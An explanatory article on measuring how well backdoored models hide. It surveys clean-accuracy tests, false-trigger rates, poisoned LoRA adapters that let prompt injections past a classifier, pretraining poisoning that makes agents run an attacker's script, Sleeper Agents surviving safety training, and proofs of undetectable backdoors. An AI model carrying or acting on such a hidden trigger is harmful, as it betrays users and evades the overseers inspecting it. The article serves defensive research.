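# Measuring how well backdoored models hide: performance without the trigger, and what it misses

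## What a backdoored model is, and what it means for it to be hidden

A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody has trained or written into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a pattern in an image or some other condition on the input, and the behaviour it switches on is called the payload. On all other inputs, the model works normally. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of American street signs that misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever a particular sticker was on them, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%.

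Microsoft distinguishes backdoors from malware in a 2026 post on its security blog. A model file can carry malicious code that runs when somebody loads it, and conventional scanners look for such code. A backdoor is in the weights, the large tables of numbers that training produces, so there is no suspicious code to find. Gu and colleagues explain how a backdoor works by describing two networks side by side. One performs the task, the other detects the trigger, and a final layer lets the second network override the first. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user has fixed the architecture, so training has to put both functions into the same weights.

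Most researchers who call a backdoored model stealthy mean that it scores as well as a clean model on inputs without the trigger. This matters to an attacker because people won't keep using a model that performs badly. But it is a fairly weak measure of hiding, because it only shows that the model would get past an inspector who does nothing except run it on ordinary inputs.

### A model that agrees after a secret phrase

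*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example: a small open language model fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrow task, to answer questions about capital cities. Users often include a guess in the question, and the fine-tuning teaches the model to ignore it. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model still answers Lima. But some of the training questions begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the target answers to those questions agree with whatever the user suggested. After training, the model answers Quito when the same Peru question begins with "Quartz ledger:".

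Clean accuracy (some papers write "benign accuracy") is the share of clean inputs, those without the trigger, that the model answers correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, which here means that the model goes along with the wrong suggestion. Khilar measures each on 96 prompts. Attack success is near 1.00, and clean accuracy is about 0.88, the same as for a counterpart without the backdoor. Finding the trigger phrase by luck is practically impossible, because it is four tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which a language model reads text) and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ strings of that length.

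A third number, the poisoning rate, is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's chosen output. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) survey 183 backdoor defences in *SoK* and write the rate as $\epsilon = M/N$, for $M$ altered examples in a training set of $N$. They find that 1% and 5% are the most common values in the literature, so Khilar's 12.5% is relatively high.

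Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, put the behaviour of a backdoored language model into a formula. Let $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives output $y$ to input $x$, and let $T$ be the trigger. The model then follows a conditional policy:

$$
p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p_\theta^{t}(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\[2pt] p_\theta^{b}(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
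$$

Here $p^t$ is the target behaviour and $p^b$ is the baseline behaviour. In the Quartz ledger model, $p^t$ puts nearly all its probability on the user's suggestion, and $p^b$ puts most of it on the true capital. The attack success rate summarises the upper row, and clean accuracy summarises the lower one. Clean test inputs never sample the upper row, however many are used. The formula also does not require $p^b$ to equal the output distribution of a model that never had a backdoor, and two models can both score 0.88 while getting different questions wrong.

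In practice, the line between the rows is less sharp. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their backdoored models random fragments of the trigger, a single token of it set off the payload about half the time in a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, though other models were harder to set off. This is the reason for another measure, the false trigger rate, which is the share of inputs without the full trigger that still produce the payload. Ordinary use might expose a backdoor with a high false trigger rate.

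### Who inspects the model, and what they hold

A black-box inspector can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, while a white-box inspector can look inside it. Definitions of "white-box" vary, however. Abad and colleagues reserve the term for someone with the weights, the training procedure and the training data, and call someone who has the weights but not the data grey-box. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies "white-box" to any detector that receives a complete description of the model. Someone who has only downloaded the model is therefore grey-box under the first definition and white-box under the second. It is safer to state which of the following the inspector has: outputs, weights, training data and a reference model. A reference model is a trusted model to compare with the suspect, such as the base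 model or a clean fine-tune of it.

**A downloaded model or adapter.** Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, considers a developer who downloads a ready-made classifier to protect an application against prompt injection (text that tries to hijack a language model's instructions). The download is a LoRA adapter, a small file of weight changes that the developer merges into a public base model. If the adapter has a backdoor, anyone who knows the trigger can get an injection past the classifier. The developer has the weights of both the adapter and the base model, can see the outputs on any test input and, with some extra work, can get a clean adapter for the same task. The developer doesn't have the training data or know the trigger.

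Other papers assume the downloader has less to work with. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume only the model files, with no second model for comparison. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) considers defenders with and without a known-clean copy of the base model. Those with a copy can compare weights directly, while those without one must instead search for candidate triggers, probe activations and study outputs in context. The paper also warns against relying on a checksum from the same untrusted source as the model, because a match confirms only that the file is the one the source meant to supply, not how the model behaves.

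*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) goes further and assumes a downloader who works only from inputs and outputs. Downloaders have the model's weights on disk, so the assumption makes more sense as a description of what most users are equipped to do than of what they could access. Customers of a hosted model really are limited to inputs and outputs. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a company that builds an application on a model it can reach only through an interface, and whose publisher is the attacker. The company can't use Microsoft's scanner, which needs the model files.

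In outsourced training, the setting that Gu and colleagues made standard, a user sends an architecture and a training set to a contractor and gets trained parameters back. The user has the weights, the outputs, the training set and a held-out validation set that the contractor never sees. The user accepts the model if its accuracy on the validation set is at least some target $a^*$, which might come from a service agreement or from a simpler model that the user trained in-house. Having the training set is less useful than it seems, because the contractor may add examples to its copy, change the training procedure or set the weights by hand. A proper reference model is also hard to get, since training one is the expense the user wanted to avoid.

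Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that orders a loan classifier from a contractor. The bank can easily check accuracy on held-out applicants, but random spot checks will miss misbehaviour on inputs that are rare among real applicants. A malicious contractor could then sell customers the small change to their details that gets a loan approved.

An attacker can plant a backdoor during pretraining without access to the model, by publishing documents online and waiting for a developer to scrape them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make every size produce gibberish after a trigger. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training tokens. In their experiments, success depended on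 the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data, so the poisoning rate is a poor guide to danger at this scale. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that poisoning 0.1% of a pretraining corpus planted a backdoor without degrading capability on clean inputs, and that the backdoor survived the later training that turns a raw model into an agent that uses tools.

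The developer of such a model is better equipped to inspect it than anyone else, with access to its outputs, weights and complete training data, but the 250 poisoned documents are still hard to find because they make up only about 420,000 of the corpus's 260 billion tokens. Neither the developer nor anyone downstream has a clean version of the model for comparison. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base shows only what changed between them, so it may miss a backdoor that was already in the base.

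### Four things that papers call stealth

With such different inspectors, "stealthy" means different things in different papers. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) observe in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that how stealth is measured depends on what the defender can do. They add that most research looks at performance on clean test sets and at how natural the poisoned examples look, and that few papers consider a defender who actively runs a detector. Researchers use "stealthy" for at least four properties.

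- *An inconspicuous trigger.* The person to fool is someone who reads the inputs or the training data. In text, a natural sentence is less conspicuous than a rare word dropped in at random; in images, an attack named WaNet bends the picture very slightly where older attacks pasted on a patch.
- *Normal behaviour on clean inputs.* This is the sense in which Lelle uses the word: the adapter must match a benign one on standard task metrics over a held-out test set. The person to fool is a user or a tester who does not know the trigger.
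- *Representations that do not stand out.* A representation is the vector of internal activations that a model computes for an input at a given layer. If triggered inputs form a cluster of their own, away from the clean inputs of the class they imitate, someone who records activations on both may notice.
- *Parameters that do not stand out.* The backdoor may depend on a few neurons, channels or weights that are unusually sensitive to the trigger or unusually influential on the output. Someone who examines the weights can look for such a concentration.

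None of these implies the others. Abad and colleagues cite WaNet as hard to notice in the input but easy to notice in the representations, and Adap-Blend as the reverse. Papers can also disagree about the same attack. Abad and colleagues list a third attack, Grond, as stealthy in every space, whereas *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) rates the family that includes Grond as leaving a large mark on the input. The two papers share several authors, so the disagreement is more likely to come from the choice of measurements than from a dispute between research groups. Tajalli and colleagues also correlated the measures and concluded that they are not interchangeable.

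Only 9 of the 183 defence papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed report any result on how stealthy the attacks were. That count excludes papers that propose attacks, which may report stealth results more often.

### What nobody can observe, and what they can

Tajalli and colleagues distinguish latent stealth from footprints. Latent stealth is how hard it is to tell the backdoored system from a benign one under any relevant inspection. Researchers want to know this but can't observe it directly, because no finite list of metrics and detectors covers every inspection that someone might try. They can observe footprints, which are measurable differences that a backdoor leaves in inputs, representations or parameters. A footprint's size is always specific to the place examined and the measure used.

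A backdoor that gets past one detector may still leave a footprint, because detectors are incomplete and another may pick up a trace that the first missed. Papers less often point out that a large footprint shows only that evidence exists, not that a given person could find it. A researcher who measures a footprint usually knows the trigger. Tajalli and colleagues' measures on representations require triggered images, and one of their measures on parameters also requires a benign model trained on the same data. An inspector who has neither cannot compute those quantities, however large they are.

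Whether a backdoor is hidden depends on who is looking, so a claim that it is hidden is incomplete without saying who. Goldwasser and colleagues criticize earlier work for using "undetectable" colloquially, which led research groups to trade escalating claims of detection and evasion. Under their cryptographic definition, a backdoor is undetectable relative to an honest training procedure if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the models that procedure produces from the attacker's. The definition has a black-box version, in which the algorithm can only query the model, and a white-box version, in which it receives the architecture and every weight. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) adopts the same definition. Anyone who uses it has to say what the suspect model is being compared with, what the inspector can see, and how much computation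 the inspector can use.

Whether the backdoor in the Quartz ledger model counts as hidden depends on what the person inspecting it has access to. A tester who can only prompt the model, and doesn't know the trigger phrase, sees a clean accuracy of 0.88 and nothing wrong. Without running the model, an auditor who has its weights, the base model and a few clean fine-tunes can compute a statistic devised by Khilar that ranks "ledger" as the most suspicious word in the vocabulary.

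## Tests on inputs without the trigger: how they are run and what they find

A clean accuracy of 0.88 means little until a tester knows what the same model would have scored without a backdoor. The usual test is therefore a comparison. A researcher trains two models on the same task, one with poisoned examples in its training data and one without, runs both on the same held-out clean inputs, and takes the difference in clean accuracy:

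$$
\text{drop}=\text{acc}(f_{\text{clean}})-\text{acc}(f_{\text{backdoored}})
$$

The usual evidence of stealth is a drop in performance close to zero. Yan and colleagues write, "Most research evaluates stealthiness through the model's performance on clean test sets". The other common measure is how natural the poisoned examples look.

A general-purpose language model has no single task, so researchers compare scores on public benchmarks instead. They can also count how often the payload appears on clean prompts. This measures the harmful behaviour directly rather than through a side effect on accuracy, but it requires knowing what the payload looks like. The researchers who planted the backdoor can search thousands of outputs for it automatically, while someone who has only downloaded the model would have to recognise it on sight.

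### Clean accuracy in poisoned adapters

In a study from May 2026, Lelle measured clean accuracy for the adapter that sorts prompts into injections and benign requests. Lelle added between 15 and 24 poisoned examples to a training set of 546 ordinary ones and trained three adapters at each count, for 30 in total. The three used different random seeds, which fix random choices in training such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Mean clean accuracy at each count was between 0.945 and 0.968, with no downward trend as the count rose. An adapter trained with no poisoned examples scored 0.957, near the middle of that range. Mean attack success climbed from 0.31 to 0.94 over the same counts.

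The scores are not precise to three decimals, because the test set has only 116 prompts. The whole range from 0.945 to 0.968 is a difference of fewer than three prompts, and a single score of 0.957 has a standard error of about 0.019. In an earlier set of single runs, the highest clean accuracy, 0.974, came from an adapter with five poisoned examples, in which the backdoor had not taken hold at all. The study rules out a large loss of accuracy, but a real loss of one or two percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

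Overall accuracy can also hide a loss in one class, which matters for a classifier meant to catch injections. Lelle therefore reports the share of injections that each adapter catches without the trigger. The unpoisoned adapter caught 55 of the 60 in the test set. An adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples caught 54, but missed all 60 when the trigger came before them.

Clean accuracy also doesn't indicate how well a backdoor works. Lelle varied the rank of the adapters, which limits how much an adapter can change the base model. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was 100% at rank 16 and about 53% at rank 8, while clean accuracy barely differed between ranks.

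### Benchmarks and stray payloads after pretraining

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* covers both of the other measures. The researchers trained language models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Post-training, the later stage that made each model into a terminal agent, used only clean data. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The researchers used two triggers and two styles of poisoned document, with three training runs for every combination, and compared these with a single unpoisoned run at each size.

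After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense and school science, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. The gap was below one point at the other sizes too. The WinoGrande benchmark adds almost nothing to this comparison, because models this small score near chance on it and can't get much worse.

After post-training, the researchers gave the agents 300 ordinary requests for terminal commands. At the largest size, models trained on the more effective style of poisoned document got the first token of the command right 67.2% of the time and the whole command right 11.5%. The unpoisoned model scored 64.6% and 11.9%. These small differences, in opposite directions, are what one would expect if the poison had no effect and the runs varied a little by chance.

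The same 300 requests were used to measure how often models produced the payload without the trigger. The rate was 0.0% at every stage of post-training, for every model size, trigger and style of poison. Before post-training, only three configurations produced the payload, in at most 0.02% of responses, or one or two out of thousands.

This zero depends on the choice of prompts. The researchers also ran the 1,000 terminal tasks from one of their attack tests without the trigger. One version gave only the bare task, and the other kept the surrounding text and put a harmless identifier where the trigger had been. Post-trained models produced the payload in up to 0.04% of responses to the first version and up to 0.06% of responses to the second. Because the researchers drew 32 responses per prompt, up to 1% of prompts set off the payload at least once. A clean result on 300 prompts is compatible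 with this, because if 1% of prompts can set off a payload, a random sample of 300 will miss all of them about one time in twenty. The unpoisoned models never produced the payload, so the stray cases come from the poisoning.

### How much clean models differ from one another

Two clean models trained the same way but with different seeds will get different scores. A drop measured against one clean model therefore includes random variation from both training runs as well as the effect of the poison. If the scores of clean models have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the gap between two of them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $1.4\sigma$. A researcher with only one clean run can't estimate $\sigma$, and so can't tell whether a drop of two points is large.

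With $n$ clean runs, the researcher can compare the suspect with their average. The gap then has a standard deviation of

$$
\sigma\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{n}}
$$

which for seven runs is about $1.07\sigma$. The greater benefit is that the spread of the seven scores provides an estimate of $\sigma$ itself.

*When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) provides data of this kind for world models. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts the result of each possible action, and a separate controller uses these predictions to decide what a robot or simulated body should do. The attacker publishes a poisoned world model, and the user trains a controller on it with clean data. When the trigger appears in the camera image, the controller takes the action the attacker chose.

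The researchers trained controllers on clean and poisoned world models for four simulated tasks and scored them without the trigger. The table below gives the mean and standard deviation of the scores over several runs. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Task | Clean world model | Poisoned world model | Drop | Drop in clean standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 957.8 ± 17.5 | 961.3 ± 1.9 | −0.4% | −0.2 |
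| Cheetah run | 874.4 ± 6.7 | 860.6 ± 2.7 | 1.6% | 2.1 |
| Walker run | 490.7 ± 69.4 | 445.2 ± 9.8 | 9.3% | 0.7 |
| Quadruped walk | 697.4 ± 30.2 | 519.1 ± 21.7 | 25.6% | 5.9 |

The loss of under 2% on Cheetah run is more suspicious than the 9% loss on Walker run, because clean controllers vary much less on Cheetah run. Given the spread on Walker run, a 9% loss is unremarkable, while the Cheetah run loss is at the edge of what chance would produce. The standard deviations are rough, since they come from a handful of runs, but the comparison can't be made without them.

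Riaño and colleagues also tested the world models before any controller was involved. They ran four poisoned and seven clean checkpoints (saved models), all from independent training runs, on clean images that none had seen in training. They measured how accurately each model could reconstruct an image from its internal state and predict the next image. They also measured the divergence between the internal state the model predicted and the one it inferred after seeing what really happened. The table gives medians, with the range of the middle half of the scores in brackets. Lower is better in every row.

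| Measure on clean images | Four poisoned checkpoints | Seven clean checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (× 10⁻³) | 1.026 [0.896–1.789] | 0.865 [0.764–0.945] |
| Next-image prediction error (× 10⁻³) | 2.258 [1.963–3.644] | 2.010 [1.781–2.166] |
| Divergence between predicted and inferred state | 19.36 [17.31–25.15] | 17.24 [15.76–18.28] |

Three of the four poisoned checkpoints were within the normal variation of the clean ones on every measure. The fourth was a clear outlier, and a user who could compare it with the clean checkpoints would have had good reason to reject it. The measures cover only three distinct quantities, because the signal-to-noise ratios that the paper also lists for both kinds of image error are the same errors on a logarithmic scale.

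The poisoned group looks slightly worse as a whole, with a median outside the middle half of the clean scores in all three rows. A researcher with many poisoned checkpoints could probably show a difference in averages, but a user has to judge a single checkpoint. With only four poisoned runs, three of which blend in, the true share that blend in could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all. Because the paper gives medians and ranges instead of individual scores, readers can't see how close those three checkpoints came to looking abnormal.

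In a more sensitive test, the models predicted seven steps ahead, and the poisoned model's predictions drifted a little further from the truth than those of its clean counterpart. Riaño and colleagues concluded that users could not distinguish this difference from the effect of changing the seed unless they had a paired clean model for comparison. Someone who downloads a world model to avoid training their own is unlikely to have one.

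Seven clean runs are still not many for rejecting suspects without also rejecting good models. Suppose a user rejects any model that scores worse than all $n$ clean references. A clean suspect trained in the same way is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it comes last with probability $1/(n+1)$. The user would therefore wrongly reject half of all clean suspects with one reference, one in eight with seven, and 5% with 19. Checking several measures raises this false-positive rate, because each gives a clean suspect another chance to come last.

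How much compute these extra runs take depends on the kind of model. Lelle's adapters need only 200 training steps each, so a developer could train 19 of them. A single pretraining run of the 4-billion-parameter model in *Agentic Backdoors* took four and a half days on 16 high-end processors, so seven runs would take about 500 processor-days. The clean runs also need the same data and settings as the suspect model. Otherwise the spread partly reflects differences in training, and a real drop could fall within it and go unnoticed.

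### The 2021 proposal to count detections and false triggers

Before these studies, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) had argued in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* that the standard measures, clean accuracy and attack success, are incomplete. They don't show whether the operator who filters a text classifier's incoming text might notice a backdoor, or whether an ordinary user might notice it by setting off the payload by accident. The paper proposed a new measure for each case.

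The first is the detection success rate, the share of triggered inputs in which a simple filter finds the trigger. The filter uses perplexity, a score for how surprising a language model finds a text. It deletes each word in turn, computes the perplexity of what remains, and marks the words whose removal leaves the lowest perplexity. If the trigger is among the marked words, that counts as a detection. Yang and colleagues justify the filter with a bound for a simple language model that only looks at pairs of neighbouring words. For a text $x$ of $m$ words, deleting word $w_j$ gives

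$$
\text{PPL}(x\setminus w_j)\le C\left[\frac{\text{TF}(w_j)}{p(w_{j-1},w_{j+1})}\right]^{\frac{1}{m-1}}\text{PPL}(x)^{\frac{m}{m-1}}
$$

where $\text{TF}(w_j)$ is how often the word occurs in the language model's training text, $p(w_{j-1},w_{j+1})$ is how often its two neighbours occur side by side, and $C$ is a constant close to 1. A rare word dropped into the middle of a normal phrase has a tiny TF and neighbours that belong together. The fraction is then very small, which forces the perplexity down when the word goes. In a test on film reviews with the nonsense word "cf" as the trigger, deleting it always gave a perplexity among the lowest tenth for that review.

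An attacker can avoid this filter with a natural sentence as the trigger, but then ordinary users may write parts of it. The second measure, the false trigger rate, is meant to capture this. For a fragment $S$ of the trigger $T$, and a classifier $f$ that the attacker wants to output the label $y_T$, it is

$$
\text{FTR}(S)=\Pr\left[f(x+S)=y_T \mid y\ne y_T\right]
$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $x+S$ is the input with the fragment added. The false trigger rate of the whole trigger is the average over fragments that people might plausibly write.

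Yang and colleagues trained a backdoored classifier of film reviews to give the attacker's label whenever a review contained a sentence taken from earlier research, "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". Its accuracy on reviews without the trigger was 93.41%, compared with 93.46% for a model with no backdoor. They then added fragments of the sentence to reviews that deserved the other label and counted how often each model gave the attacker's label.

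| Text added to the review | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| The full trigger sentence | 6.21% | 95.97% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.90% | 94.41% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.70% | 92.65% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.77% | 39.59% |

The average over the three fragments is about 76%, so this backdoor would be easy to set off by accident, even though clean accuracy fell by only 0.05 points. The clean model's column provides a baseline, because even a model without the backdoor mislabels about 6% of these reviews. Yang and colleagues found that attention in the backdoored model's last layer was concentrated on the words of the trigger sentence. A fragment still drew much of that attention, which may be why it often set off the backdoor.

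The false trigger rate measures how often the model produces the payload when a review contains the fragment. Yang and colleagues add the fragment to every test review because too few reviews contain it naturally for a reliable count. The rate is therefore not the share of users who would run into the backdoor, which also depends on how often people write the fragment. Ordinary clean accuracy can miss the problem for the same reason. If only a few test reviews in a thousand contain such a phrase, even a false trigger rate of 94% hardly changes overall accuracy.

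Yang and colleagues then built an attack that scored better than earlier ones on both of their measures. In 2022, Cui, Yuan and colleagues, in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, took up the part of the proposal about conspicuous triggers. They measured how much a trigger raises a text's perplexity and number of grammatical errors, and added a similarity score to check that the text keeps its meaning. On short film reviews, inserting rare words raised perplexity by 413 on average, while adding a whole sentence lowered it by 142. The similarity score showed that attacks that rewrote a review's style or grammar often changed its meaning as well, so some of their apparent success may have come from the new meaning rather than the backdoor.

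The measures that Cui and colleagues added all describe the triggered text and don't include a false trigger rate. Later work returned to accidental triggering in other forms. The test in *Agentic Backdoors* that replaces the trigger with a harmless identifier is close to what Yang and colleagues intended, and Lelle found that an adapter trained on one citation of an internet standard also responded to citations of other internet standards.

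### Backdoors that survive safety training

Safety training can fail to remove a backdoor that tests on clean inputs have missed. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately trained backdoors into language models and then applied standard safety training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers steer the model. The backdoors were still in place afterwards. A plausible reason is that this kind of training corrects what a model does on the prompts it is given. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, the payload doesn't appear, so the training doesn't correct it.

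The attackers in *Sleeper Agents* controlled the model's fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors* extended the result to an attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining data. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, harmless post-training made the backdoor more effective. The largest models produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of triggered prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate before post-training was only 30%, probably because the models had not yet learned the chat format. A second trigger, a rare string of characters, worked on far fewer prompts, and its rate fell from 13.1% to 10.5% over the same stages.

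Riaño and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to repair a poisoned world model by training it further on clean data. After moderate repair, the controller scored 952 on clean inputs and 17 with the trigger present. A clean world model that went through the same repair scored 957 and 955, which shows that the trigger image does no harm by itself. Much more aggressive training removed the backdoor but cut the clean score to roughly 650–670, so a user who checked only clean scores would have preferred the moderate repair, which left the backdoor in place.

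### What a clean test can catch

Clean tests are good at catching poisoning that harms performance on the task itself. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared a backdoor with label flipping, which gives random training examples wrong labels and uses no trigger. They poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the data for three simple classifiers of small images. Label flipping lowered clean accuracy by up to 7.1 percentage points. The backdoor usually lowered it by less than one point, yet worked on at least 96.7% of triggered images in every case.

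But the two ranges overlap. One backdoored classifier, a linear support vector machine, lost 3.3 points at the highest poisoning rate. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points to label flipping, even with a fifth of its labels wrong. The loss on a clean test can therefore depend on how robust the model is, as well as on the type of attack. Khan and Abusaqer trained each model once per condition, so the smaller differences could be noise.

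A careful buyer would have caught several of the attacks in the world-model study. The poisoned Quadruped model lost a quarter of its score, and one of the four audited checkpoints was plainly abnormal. With a very faint trigger on another task, average clean success fell from 81% to 45%, with a standard deviation of about 40 points between runs. The attack still steered the controller, but some of the models would have been too poor to use. An attacker can discard such failures before publishing, so the poisoned models that reach users are likely to perform better than the average one.

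Clean tests directly measure the harm a backdoor does to people who never type the trigger. Lelle's adapter with 50 poisoned examples missed one more injection out of 60 than the unpoisoned one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Stray payloads can matter even at low rates. An agent that runs the attacker's script in 0.06% of its responses, the highest rate in *Agentic Backdoors* after post-training, would do so about six times in 10,000 requests without anyone using the trigger.

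## Why passing a clean test says little, and what theory proves about detection

Clean tests mostly miss backdoors because ordinary inputs almost never contain the trigger. Let $q$ be the probability that an ordinary input contains it, and suppose the backdoor changes the model's answers only on those inputs. Even if the model gets every triggered input wrong, its average accuracy falls by at most $q$. For a trigger that occurs in one input in a million, the drop is at most 0.0001 percentage points.

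A tester might still come across the trigger by luck. The probability that at least one of $n$ independent test inputs contains it is

$$
1-(1-q)^n
$$

If each random test input has a one-in-a-million chance $q$ of triggering the backdoor, a tester who tries $n = 10{,}000$ inputs has about a 1% chance of triggering it at least once. To raise that chance to 95%, the tester needs roughly $3/q$ inputs, or three million.

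Even if a test input contains the trigger, the tester still has to notice the bad output. A model with 88% accuracy, like the Quartz ledger model, gets about 1,200 of 10,000 inputs wrong without the trigger, and the trigger would add one more. That error might stand out if the payload is a command that downloads a script, but probably not if it is the wrong capital city.

The effect on the overall score is far too small to see. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 88% has a standard error of

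$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.88\times 0.12}{1000}}\approx 0.0103
$$

or about one percentage point. This is some ten thousand times the largest effect that the one-in-a-million trigger can have. The benchmark would need about 100 billion questions to bring its standard error down to the size of that effect.

### Why clean and backdoored models both pass

Even an enormous test would have a second problem, because attackers train for the performance it measures. Yan and colleagues describe the attacker's aim as a model that performs well on clean inputs and gives the attacker's label on triggered ones. Under the definition in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026), a classifier counts as backdoored only if its error rate on clean inputs is so close to a well-trained model's that users don't notice the difference. An attacker who poisons training data can often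 achieve this with little extra effort, since most of the examples are still clean and correctly labeled.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a pass should change a buyer's mind:

$$
\text{LR}=\frac{\Pr(\text{pass}\mid\text{backdoored})}{\Pr(\text{pass}\mid\text{clean})}
$$

Multiplying the odds of a backdoor before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. Suppose that 95% of clean models pass and 94% of backdoored ones do. The ratio is then 0.99, and a buyer who thought there was a 1% chance of a backdoor should lower that estimate to 0.99%. A failure is only slightly more informative. Backdoored models fail 6% of the time and clean ones 5%, so the ratio is 1.2 and the buyer's estimate should rise to about 1.2%.

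These percentages are invented, and real ratios can be further from 1. In the world-model audit, where three of the four poisoned checkpoints looked normal, the ratio for a pass would be about 0.75 if every clean checkpoint passed. But whenever the attacker has matched clean accuracy, the ratio stays close to 1, however precisely the test measures that accuracy.

### "No significant drop" does not mean "equivalent"

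Suppose a clean model scores 88.0% on 1,000 questions and a backdoored one scores 87.5%. If the two scores are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −2.4 to 3.4 points. The interval includes zero, so the drop is not statistically significant, but it also includes a loss of three points, which many users would care about. A researcher who tested on only 100 questions would be even less likely to find a significant drop, because a small test can reliably detect only large drops.

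Showing that two models are equivalent takes a different test. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, such as one percentage point, and the usual method requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to fit within it. At 88% accuracy, this takes about 5,700 questions per model, even if the observed difference is zero. Comparing the models question by question on the same test can reduce that number. If one model is right and the other wrong on 4% of the questions, about 1,100 are enough.

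Even a successful equivalence test gives little evidence about whether a model has a backdoor. A model whose average accuracy is within one point of a clean model's could still have a backdoor that makes it answer every triggered input wrongly, as long as fewer than 1% of inputs contain the trigger. Using the test to rule out a trigger that appears in one in a million inputs would require a margin of one in a million, which again takes hundreds of billions of questions unless the two models almost always agree.

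### Backdoors that do show up in clean tests

All of this depends on $q$ being tiny, which it isn't for every backdoor. An attacker may want victims to activate the payload themselves by mentioning a common name or topic. A reasonably large test set would then contain the trigger many times.

A backdoor can also respond to near-matches of its trigger. If a share $r$ of ordinary inputs contains a near-match, and the false trigger rate on those inputs is $f$, the payload appears on about $q+rf$ of ordinary inputs. In the film-review experiment by Yang and colleagues, one fragment of the trigger sentence set off the payload 94% of the time. If one review in a thousand contained such a fragment, a tester would need about 3,200 reviews to have a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once.

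Near-matches may be common. Khilar thinks it plausible that fine-tuning a model to respond to one trigger also makes it respond to close variants. Khilar also cites a 2024 result by Xian and colleagues that a backdoor unavoidably reduces clean performance somewhat, and reduces it more when the trigger resembles a lot of clean data. Clean tests are therefore a reasonable check for leaky backdoors and common triggers, but they remain nearly useless against a rare trigger that the model recognises precisely.

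### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

Inspectors can also test a model on unusual inputs or read its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some backdoors, neither method helps.

The first theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, an attacker can backdoor the output of any training procedure so that no efficient black-box inspector can tell the result from an honest model. An inspector is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. It may choose any inputs, but can't find even one on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The two models therefore have equal accuracy on clean data, since a test set is one way of choosing inputs. Goldwasser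 and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from someone who reads the weights.

The second theorem covers an inspector with all the weights and the training data, but only for a much narrower class of models, called random Fourier feature models. These have one hidden layer with random weights that are never trained, and an output layer trained in the normal way. No efficient inspector can tell a backdoored model of this kind from one without a backdoor if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another type of network with one random hidden layer, assuming that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA here means detecting that random data vary slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

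In both white-box results, the attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who checks that the contractor followed the procedure would therefore also have to check where the random numbers came from.

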